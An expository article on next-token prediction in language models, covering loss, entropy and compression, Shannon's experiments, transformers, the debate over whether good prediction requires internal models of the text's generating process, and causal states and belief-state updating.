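# Next-token prediction and internal models of structure in language models

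## What next-token prediction is, and why predicting is compressing

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on next-token prediction. The model reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens with the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word may well be "blue", "green" or "clear" but is probably not "refrigerator". Training adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text and produces a base model, which later stages turn into an assistant.

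Models that began this way now write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and researchers disagree about what goes on inside them. Some argue that predicting hard text well forces a model to represent whatever produced the text, such as the position on the board behind a list of chess moves. Others point to models that predict very well using many shallow rules. The answer depends partly on what next-token prediction rewards, and the mathematics for working that out dates from the 1940s.

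### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Tokens are usually words or parts of words, but they also include punctuation and markers for the start and end of a text. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. The word "tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-3 had about 50,000 and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

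Next-token probabilities multiply into a probability for a whole text. For a text of three tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. This is the chain rule, and it is exact. Every probability distribution over texts splits up in this way, so a perfect next-token predictor would also be a perfect model of whole texts, including whatever long-range order they have.

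The product of thousands of such probabilities is tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave each token in the text. A lower loss means better predictions. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "the cat sat" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The text then has probability 1/16. In base-2 logarithms, the tokens contribute 1, 2 and 1 bits, so the loss is 4/3 bits per token. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) If a model gave probability zero to a token that then appeared, its loss would be infinite, so it is better to give even unlikely tokens some probability.

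### The entropy floor and perplexity

How low can the loss go? Let P be the true distribution of the texts and Q the model's. Averaged over texts, the loss comes apart into two terms:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Training can shrink the divergence, but it cannot bring the total below the entropy.

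Suppose that after a certain context, one token follows three times in four and another follows one time in four. The entropy is 0.81 bits, and a model reaches that average loss only if it assigns the correct probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25. A model that gives the two tokens equal probability has an average loss of 1 bit. An overconfident model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.94 bits, because its loss is 3.3 bits whenever the rarer token appears.

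The true distribution of real text is unknown, and so is the lowest possible loss. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) points out that a model's measured loss is an upper bound on this minimum, and a better model might still lower the bound. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* lists the unknown minimum among the difficulties of using loss to track progress.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that splits its probability equally among eight tokens has a perplexity of 8. When the probabilities are unequal, perplexity is a kind of weighted average, which Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, describes as the average branching factor of the language. Identifying one token from a modern vocabulary with no other information takes about 16 bits, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's estimate, which is a perplexity in the tens of thousands.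 A predictor that has only the overall frequency of each token needs about 11 bits, a perplexity near 2,000. The language model in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* reached 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. These figures depend on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so careful comparisons convert them to bits per character.

### From a predictor to a compressor

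A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which a program can recover the original exactly. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into such a compressor, and the compressed file is as long as the predictor's total loss on the original, measured in bits.

To encode "the cat sat" with the same probabilities as before, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the segment for the token that actually appears, then divides that segment using the model's probabilities for the next token. If "the" has the first half of the interval, "cat" the second quarter of that half, and "sat" the upper half of that quarter, the steps are as follows.

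| Token | Probability | Interval kept | Width | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| cat | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 3 |
| sat | 0.5 | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |

The numbers from 0.1875 up to 0.25 are exactly those whose binary expansion begins 0.0011. The compressed file is therefore 0011, four bits long.

The decoder has the same model and repeats the divisions. The number lies in the first half, so the first token was "the". The decoder feeds "the" to the model, gets the same probabilities as the encoder, divides the first half accordingly, and finds the number in the segment for "cat". One more round gives "sat". To stop at the right place, the decoder needs either the length of the text or an end marker among the tokens.

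The width of the last interval is the product of the three probabilities, which by the chain rule is the probability of the text. Identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, which equals the summed loss. Rounding typically adds less than 2 bits for an entire file, according to *Lossless Compression* (2025). A token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit. A token with probability 0.99 takes about 0.0145 bits, so about 69 such tokens take one bit in total. The older Huffman method uses a whole number of bits for each symbol, so it needs at least one bit even for a nearly certain symbol. Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987) observed in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* that this inefficiency is greatest with good models, because their predictions are often nearly certain.

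They also showed how much the result depends on the model. The same coder needed five decimal digits for their sample message, the five symbols "eaii!", under a crude fixed model of letter frequencies, which saved nothing. It needed only three under a model with the right frequencies for that message.

Language models do very well at this. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, joined an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, where the common program gzip managed 32.3%. Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, but it also shrank image patches further than the PNG format does and speech further than FLAC, both of which engineers designed for such data. Random bytes came out slightly larger than they went in, as one would expect, since they contain no regularity to exploit.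 (These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which a strict accounting would add.)

A compressor can also serve as a predictor. The method is to append each candidate for the next symbol to a text, compress the result, and count the extra bits. A candidate that adds k bits gets probability 2⁻ᵏ. Delétang and colleagues used gzip in this way to continue half-finished images, with noisy results.

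So every regularity that a model misses adds bits to its training loss. But the equivalence between prediction and compression holds for any source of probabilities, and gzip works largely by finding repeated strings. A short compressed file is evidence that the predictor has captured structure in the data, but it doesn't show in what form.

### Shannon's experiments and the limits of counting

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out most of this before anyone could build a good predictor. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he defined entropy and proved that no code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy. He also produced imitations of English from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. When all symbols were equally likely, the output was gibberish. When each letter depended on the two before it, the output included pronounceable scraps such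 as "PONDENOME" and "DEMONSTURES". When each word depended on the one before it, the output included "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

Shannon needed no tables to make the letter-pair and word samples. He opened a book at random, read until he met the current letter or word, and wrote down the one that followed. Then he opened the book somewhere else and looked for that new letter or word. He remarked that the samples read well across stretches about twice as long as the range used to make them. He stopped at pairs of words because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

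Computers removed the labour of counting, but nearly all sensible long sequences are still too rare to count. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token sequences. Williamson mentions a collection of over a billion five-word sequences from the internet of 2006, and such tables were useful in older translation systems. Yet when he searched Google for "tickled an echidna", it found no instances. A table of counts gives such a phrase a probability of zero, or a small number after an ad hoc correction, even though it is good English. To predict well from long contexts, a system has to treat new contexts as similar to ones it has seen.

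People predict text without effort. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each guess. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon pointed out that one could throw away every correctly guessed letter and still recover the passage, given an "identical twin" of the subject who would make the same guesses. The twin corresponds to the decoder's copy of the model.

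In a further version, the subject kept guessing until he was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He used the frequencies of these numbers to calculate upper and lower limits on the entropy. With about 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all symbols were equally likely, it would be about 4.75 bits. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error, but the preceding text evidently determines most of what a letter could convey.

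*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models, using web text and much longer contexts. At 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. Shannon thought the entropy leveled off around there, but the models' loss per character kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, partly because longer contexts made a larger share of tokens almost certain. The paper also tracked one model during training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more gradually. Much of the last reduction in loss therefore comes from dependencies that span pages, far longer than those involved in spelling and grammar.

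### How a transformer makes its predictions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer is a long calculation that depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes something from the list at every position and adds the result back to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis around this running total, called the residual stream. The lists of numbers that the network computes along the way are called its activations.

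A layer has two parts. In the first, called attention, each position collects information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the activations there. The second processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the list of activations at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

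Attention at each position covers only that token and earlier ones, so later text cannot affect the prediction. This saves a lot of work in training because a single forward pass over a text of 2,000 tokens gives a prediction at all 2,000 positions, and the training program scores them together. The program then performs gradient descent, calculating which way a slight change to each parameter would lower the loss and moving every parameter a small step in that direction. Williamson reproduces samples from a small transformer being trained on Shakespeare. After 200 steps it produced almost random letters, after 1,000 it produced words and a character's name in capitals, and after 2,400 its output could pass for Shakespeare at a glance.

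A model writes more slowly than it reads, because the later tokens do not exist yet. After each forward pass, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the next pass begins. A 500-token reply takes 500 passes. Williamson says this is why AI companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs. Nobody specifies what the intermediate activations should contain, so it takes experiments to find out whether they come to contain anything like a model of the world behind the text.

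### Three standards for an internal model

A text's generating process is whatever produced it, such as a grammar, a game's rules, a running program or a person reasoning. The state of that process at a given moment is the set of facts that determine how it can continue. An internal model is activity inside a network that tracks this state and that the network uses to make its predictions. Evidence for an internal model can meet three increasingly strict standards, and noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can illustrate the differences between them.

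Suppose a network is trained on games of noughts and crosses between players who choose among the free squares at random. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row. Each game is a list of moves, which might begin 5, 2, 9, 4, followed by an end marker when a player completes a line or the board is full. The training data contains only these lists, never the board. The state is the position on the board, meaning which squares hold a cross, which hold a nought, and which are empty.

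The state is *decodable* if someone can read it from the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to identify a chosen fact, such as whether square 9 holds a cross. If the probe is right in games it did not train on, the activations contain the information, but the language model may not use it to make predictions.

The network *uses* the state if changing the state changes its output in the way the rules require. For example, square 1 is free after the moves 5, 2, 9, 4. An experimenter intervenes by deliberately changing the activations so that they represent square 1 as taken, while leaving the text alone. If the network was relying on that part of its activations, the probability of the move 1 should drop to almost zero.

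The state is *coherent* if it is consistent across all histories and carries over to new tasks. The lists 5, 2, 9, 4 and 9, 4, 5, 2 lead to the same position, so the network should give the same probabilities after both. If the next move is 1, crosses fill the diagonal, and the network should predict the end marker in either case. With a little further training, it should also identify the winning squares in positions it has rarely encountered.

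A network could predict most of these games with a much simpler rule that gives equal probability to every number that has not yet appeared. After 5, 2, 9, 4, the rule gives each of the five free squares a probability of one fifth. This is exactly right, so the loss on the next token is at its minimum of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. A rule like this, which gives the right answer in many cases without representing the full structure, is a heuristic. The network would need to record which squares were taken, so a probe could find that record and the intervention on square 1 would succeed. But the rule ignores who holds which square, so the network could not detect when a line was complete, and its loss would rise above the minimum only where a game might end.

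## The argument from hard text: proofs, programs and detective stories

A simple rule predicts most of a game of noughts and crosses because each move depends on so little. In other kinds of text, a single token can depend on pages of reasoning. The symbol that completes a line of a proof is one example, and the number that a program prints is another. Several researchers argue that a network cannot predict such tokens well without modelling whatever produced them. Their argument has three premises:

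1. For some tokens, a predictor can do well only by computing what the generating process computed.
2. Training lowers the loss on those tokens.
3. A network that computes what the generating process computed has an internal model of that process.

Premise 1 would be false if a simpler rule predicted the tokens equally well. The relevant evidence includes mathematical results about what an optimal predictor must keep track of, and experiments with networks that predict accurately but represent the domain incoherently. Premise 2 would be false if hard tokens were too rare to influence training, or if the computation did not fit into a forward pass. Evidence on this comes from studies of what transformers can compute and from the abilities models gained as their loss fell. Premise 3 depends on what counts as an internal model. Researchers test it by using probes and interventions, and by tracing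 circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### A missing symbol in a proof

Williamson made the case with two guessing exercises in his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. For the easier one, he hid a word in the opening of Mary Everest Boole's *Philosophy and Fun of Algebra* (1909), a passage about a monkey called Genius. The reader has very little context, and several words would fit. Williamson thinks most people imagine next-token prediction as this kind of statistical game, and so see a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a program that strings likely words together without understanding them.

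The other exercise comes from a proof in Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry* (1977). The proof projects a curve onto a plane and then onto a line. It lists the points where the projection to the line is ramified, roughly where points of the curve that usually land apart come together. The passage breaks off after the words "but not at". A reader who knows what proofs look like will expect a symbol for a point. The paragraph alone doesn't determine which point, but someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

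That follows only if there is no easier way to find the symbol. A model may have memorised a page from a well-known textbook, so the example is more convincing for proofs that are new to the model. Even in a new proof, a crude rule such as choosing the most recently mentioned point might often succeed.

### What the symbol is worth

Suppose ten symbols could plausibly fill the gap. A reader who knows only the genre gives each a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A reader who follows the proof and gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.0145 bits. If one token in 200 is like this, following the proofs lowers the average loss by 3.31/200, or about 0.017 bits per token.

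That is a very small change. The language model in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* had a perplexity of about 12.9, and an improvement of 0.017 bits per token would lower it by a little over 1%, to about 12.8. A compressed file of a million tokens would shrink by about two kilobytes. But a predictor that uses only the genre can't get this improvement by modeling the genre better.

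A crude rule can achieve part of this reduction in loss, however. Suppose the most recently mentioned point is correct seven times in ten. If a model gives that point a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest equally among the other nine symbols, its average loss is 1.83 bits. The model achieves almost half of the possible improvement without using any geometry. Training therefore rewards the crude rule too, and the rule may be much easier to learn. Following the proof would then reduce the loss by only about another 1.8 bits for each such symbol.

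The average loss also doesn't show where an improvement came from. If one token in twenty is a comma, predicting each comma better by a third of a bit would lower the average as much as following every proof. OpenAI expects that as models approach the entropy floor, smaller gains in perplexity will go with larger leaps in intelligence. One would expect this if the last reducible part of the loss lies mostly in tokens like Williamson's. But the size of a gain doesn't show whether it came from those tokens, so researchers have to score them separately to find out.

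### The murderer's name

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 was released. Alan D. Thompson published the transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the murderer, and the task is to predict the next word, which is the murderer's name. Sutskever said that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

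He described text as a projection of the world. In his view, a network that compresses text well enough has to learn some representation of the process that produced it. He had early evidence from a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons corresponded to the sentiment of the review, although the network had not been trained to classify reviews. This met the lowest of the three standards for an internal model, since researchers could read the sentiment from the activations.

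The murderer's name itself adds almost nothing to the loss. With six equally likely suspects, it adds 2.58 bits, which is less than 0.00003 bits per token in a novel of 100,000 tokens. But the murderer's identity also affects other tokens, such as those in his account of where he was that night. A model that guessed the culprit early could predict many of these tokens slightly better.

A model could also predict the culprit's name without solving the crime. Writers of detective stories like to surprise their readers, so the most obvious suspect is often innocent. Because an author invents the plot, a model may learn more from the author's habits than from the alibis. If the novel is famous, the training data may contain the ending.

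Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo to identify the culprits in freely available mystery novels and short stories. In some versions, Gupta swapped the characters' names or replaced them with those of well-known people or fictional characters. The models were reliable on the unaltered texts, but some replacements made them less accurate, especially widely recognised names. Reasoning from the clues alone would not be affected by the characters' names, so the models apparently relied partly on associations with names or on memories of the stories. Current models are much stronger, but a correct answer still doesn't show how a model reached it.

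### Primes in the wrong order

A predictor may need to do something harder than the process that wrote the text. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks the reader to imagine a list somewhere on the internet in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. One line might be

8633, 89, 97.

The writer of this line could have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but the model is given 8633 first and has to find its factors. The smaller factor must be one of the 24 primes below the square root of 8633, so a model that treats them as equally likely has a loss of about 4.6 bits on that factor, while a model that can factor the number has almost none. Once 89 has appeared, a single division gives 97. If the primes came first in the line, the model would only have to multiply them.

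Yudkowsky also gives the example of a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from a text. A computer can calculate it instantly, but a good hash function is designed so that nobody can recover the text from it. He adds the results sections of scientific papers, where nature determined the numbers, and writing that people revised for days before publishing. (A published proof similarly leaves out the search that led to it.) He concludes that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whoever wrote the text.

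These cases show that premise 1 needs a broader wording. The writer of the list computed a product, but a good predictor has to factor it. The examples also show a weakness in premise 2. Yudkowsky says that GPT won't succeed with primes of significant size, and no efficient predictor can be expected to succeed, no matter how much doing so would lower its loss.

### A program and its output

Programs are the clearest case, because the generating process is completely known. Suppose a text contains this short program, written in the language Python, followed by what it prints:

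```
total = 0
for n in [4, 7, 2]:
    if n > 3:
        total = total + n
    else:
        total = total - n
print(total)
```

The program goes through the list 4, 7, 2. It adds each number greater than 3 to the total and subtracts any other number.

| What runs | Value of n | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | none yet | 0 |
| First time round the loop: 4 is greater than 3, so add it | 4 | 4 |
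| Second time: 7 is greater than 3, so add it | 7 | 11 |
| Third time: 2 is not greater than 3, so subtract it | 2 | 9 |
| `print(total)` | 2 | 9, which appears as output |

The token to predict is "9". A model that has learned only that such programs print small whole numbers might give each number from 0 to 19 the same probability, for a loss of 4.32 bits. A model that adds up the list will predict 13. Adding works for any list whose numbers all exceed 3, so it could look successful for a long time in training. Changing the 2 in the program to a 5 changes the output to 16. To predict well on all lists, a model has to use the comparison as well as the numbers.

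The model does not have to imitate the computer step by step. It could add all three numbers to get 13 and then subtract the 2 twice, which also gives 9 and the same loss. Such a model never represents the running total of 11, so it does not track the state of the program as it runs, and premise 3 is doubtful for it. If the `print` line were inside the loop, the output would be 4, 11, 9, and the model would have to predict each running total. What a network needs to represent therefore depends on which facts affect the tokens in its training data.

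### Meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no amount of prediction could teach a model the meaning of what it reads. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they distinguish form, the observable marks of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the intentions they serve to communicate. Language models train on form alone, so they can never learn meaning if it cannot be learned from form.

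In one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, an octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people on land. The question is whether it could learn to take the place of one of them without ever experiencing life on land. In another, a system reads source code and has to learn what the programs do. Bender and Koller thought this might be impossible, because code alone contains no information about how to run it.

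One reply is that real collections of code contain more than bare programs. Programmers write tests, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, and mostly expect them to pass. A reader of many such lines could begin to work out what assignment does. A program followed by its output provides similar evidence. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such evidence is enough, even for a learner with unlimited data.

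Their imaginary learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. After a finite number of questions, it must give each expression a representation. A separate procedure, which cannot ask questions, must then tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first match. The position of that match in the order is the expression's representation. If shorter strings come first, the first match for both "2+6" and "4+4" is "8", so the two sums get the same representation, which shows that they are equal. The search always ends because every expression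 equals itself. Merrill and colleagues show that this positive result extends to other relations of meaning, such as entailment, where one statement follows from another.

Most programs are not like this, because a variable such as x can have different values in different places. Pronouns in natural languages are similar. For such languages, Merrill and colleagues constructed a case in which the learner must fail. Each program contains a visible number n and tests whether n is less than a hidden number M, which is the same in all the programs and may be infinite. The learner has to work out when the test gives the same value as `True`. Suppose it asks about n = 1, n = 10 and n = 1,000, and the test matches `True` each time. M could be infinite, so that the test always matches, or it could be 1,001, so that the test stops matching at n = 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because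 no finite number of questions can rule out every finite M.

Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's case, and they expect natural language to be harder still, though they prove nothing about it. The result matters less for the argument from hard text than it seems to, because it requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. A human programmer with the same evidence could not identify M either. But if n could not exceed a million, the learner could halve the range with each question and, after about 20, either find M or establish that it is larger than a million. Loss is also an average over the text that occurs, so a model that is wrong only about numbers larger than any it has seen has very little added to its loss.

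Merrill and colleagues accept that a system that has only text does not understand "cat" if understanding the word means being able to pick out cats in the world. An internal model in the sense of premise 3 doesn't require that ability, since a network could keep track of `total` or of a chess position without any connection to physical objects. Sutskever, in his conversation with Huang, suggested that text also contains a good deal of information about the physical world. He gave the example of networks that had never seen an image but could still tell that red is more similar to orange than to blue. He added that some facts take far more words to learn than pictures, but that with trillions of words a model can learn many of them. His example concerns relations among colours, the kind of thing that the learner in Merrill and colleagues' proof can also recover, and doesn't show that a network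 knows what red looks like.

### Thinking in order to predict, or copying the steps

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in April 2023 in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he pointed out that the loss alone does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking. The model might think in order to predict what a human would say, or it might predict the steps of a human's reasoning and reach good conclusions because those steps lead to them.

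Christiano gave the example of predicting the outcome of a news story. A model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the written reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people take. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, since a model also picks up unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. A model near the limit of prediction would hardly need the human steps, but Christiano thought AI would transform the world well before reaching that limit, so how much models need those steps is an empirical question.

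Suppose the text of the program above also included "total is 4, total is 11, total is 9" before the output. The model would then need only one small calculation for each new total, and it could copy the last total as the output without working out the whole result internally. Much human writing contains such steps, from school exercises to long proofs. A model can learn a great deal from them and still be poor at predicting tokens that depend on steps nobody wrote down. So a correct final answer after several written steps is weaker evidence for an internal model of the whole process than the same answer with no written steps.

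### Is prediction harder than being human?

Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one critic agreed that prediction does not stop at human ability but rejected this comparison. The critic argued that one of the human brain's tasks is to predict sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. The critic gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data analysis behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. To predict the data, the friend's brain would need a model of particle collisions and of the detectors.

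A fair comparison between predicting internet text and managing human life would have to specify how well each must be done. People can manage human life but could not predict internet text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 could not manage human life, so neither fact shows that either task is harder.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was arguing against people who thought that a system trained on human writing could never exceed the abilities of the humans who wrote it. A later defender in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that training keeps pushing a model to improve even after it predicts as well as a person, because further improvements still lower the loss, and the critic did not dispute this.

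Sutskever had given a different reason in *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could work out how a hypothetical person with greater insight than anyone alive would behave, by extrapolating from what it had learned about why ordinary people behave as they do. This assumes that the model has learned the causes of human behaviour and not merely its usual patterns, so it cannot also be evidence that models learn such causes.

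### The perfect predictor and the trained one

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between claims about a perfect predictor and claims about a trained network. If the next token depends on some fact, a predictor with the lowest possible loss must give probabilities that depend on that fact too. This holds mathematically for the symbol in Hartshorne, the output of the program and even the factors of enormous numbers. But a trained network's loss is above the minimum. With the numbers used earlier, a network whose loss is 0.017 bits per token above the minimum might follow no proofs at all and predict everything else perfectly.

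We can infer very little about an imperfect player from how hard it is to play perfectly. An example from the debate over Yudkowsky's essay is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. You would have to break the encryption to play perfectly, but a program that wins a third of its games need not have learned anything about codes, because random play does equally well.

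Limited resources also affect what is worth learning. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read a person's entire social media history and can give a 20% probability to the next nonsense word that person makes up. The critic on the Alignment Forum replied that any system of bounded size would gain more by using its capacity to improve other predictions, because such strings are rare and working out how a particular person invents them would take enormous effort.

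The premises also don't predict when a given ability will appear. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had not been clear in advance which capabilities would come at which level of perplexity. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky agreed that no one had predicted it.

Some sceptics mistakenly infer from the simple training task that the mechanism must be simple too. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but people can use the brains it shaped to do maths without thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that the brain seems to learn largely by predicting sensory input. On this account, prediction describes how a system was built, and finding out how it works requires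 examining its internals.

His example is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, since the line break is a token. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far in the line as positions along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. It could instead have used a lookup table of which tokens usually precede a break.

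Alexander then suggests that the inside of an AI, described abstractly, probably looks like a world model. The comparison with evolution does not establish this. Selection for reproduction produced both the ability to do algebra and the blink reflex, which protects the eye without any model of what is flying towards it. Training for prediction could likewise produce a careful calculation for one token and a rule of thumb for the next.

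## What an optimal predictor must keep track of

A perfect predictor can discard much of what it has read. After the moves 5, 2, 9, 4 in noughts and crosses, it needs the position on the board but not the order of the moves. A history is all the tokens so far, and for any source of text, an exact rule determines which histories a predictor may treat as the same. This rule is the part of the argument from hard text that can be proved, and it is weaker than the claim that a good predictor must compute whatever the generating process computed.

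### When two histories can be merged

A source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit might output 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. After a long history, the place in the cycle is clear, and a predictor only needs to track whether a fixed 0, a fixed 1 or a random bit comes next. The values of earlier random bits don't affect later output, so infinitely many histories reduce to three cases.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, turned this idea into a definition. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if every possible future has the same probability after both:

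P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2), for futures of every length.

"Causal" has a purely statistical meaning here. Theorems show that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire history does, and that any classification of histories that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory as the causal states, measured as the entropy of the current class. If it needs exactly as much, it is the same classification, except possibly for histories with probability zero.

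The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a mixture of different distributions is higher than the average entropy of its parts. If a class contains histories from two causal states, its prediction is such a mixture, so merging causal states makes some future harder to predict. Splitting a causal state doesn't make predictions worse. For example, a predictor could also record the latest random bit, which would use more memory without improving its predictions.

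The theory of formal languages has an older version of this result, in which a language is simply a set of allowed strings. Two beginnings are equivalent if exactly the same endings complete them. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a machine with finitely many states can recognise a language only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent beginnings, and that the smallest such machine has one state for each class. (Researchers have since used this theorem to test whether language models treat equivalent histories alike.)

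Correctly nested brackets are a simple example. The beginnings "(" and "(()" both leave one bracket open, so the same endings complete them, and a predictor can merge them. It can't merge "(" with "((", because adding ")" completes the first but not the second. There is therefore one class for each possible number of open brackets, plus one for strings such as ")(" that no ending can repair. A machine needs five states if at most three brackets may be open at once, and infinitely many if there is no limit. Causal states group histories by how probable each ending is, not just by which endings are possible, so they sometimes separate histories that belong to the same Myhill-Nerode class.

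### Inferring the state of a hidden process

A hidden Markov model is a simple generating process with a set of states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit is a hidden Markov model with three states, one for each position in the cycle.

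An observer who starts reading at an unknown place in the cycle has to work out the state from the tokens. The observer's knowledge at each moment is a belief state, meaning a probability for each state the process might be in. Let η(s) be the probability of state s given the tokens so far, and let Tₓ(s, s′) be the probability that a process in state s emits the token x and moves to state s′. The probability that x comes next *and* the process ends up in s′ is then

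Σ η(s) Tₓ(s, s′), summed over all states s.

Adding this up over every s′ gives P(x), the probability of the token x. Dividing by P(x) gives the new belief:

η′(s′) = Σ η(s) Tₓ(s, s′) / P(x).

The new belief is the old one multiplied by the matrix for the observed token and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same calculation also gives the next-token probabilities, so an observer who has the right belief and knows the matrices can predict the next token as well as possible.

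Suppose the observer reads 1, 0, 1 from the repeating source.

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random bit next | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The opening 1 was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random bit that came out as 1, with probability 1/6. Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. A random bit follows the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 follows the random bit. After two more tokens, only one position in the cycle fits the tokens seen so far.

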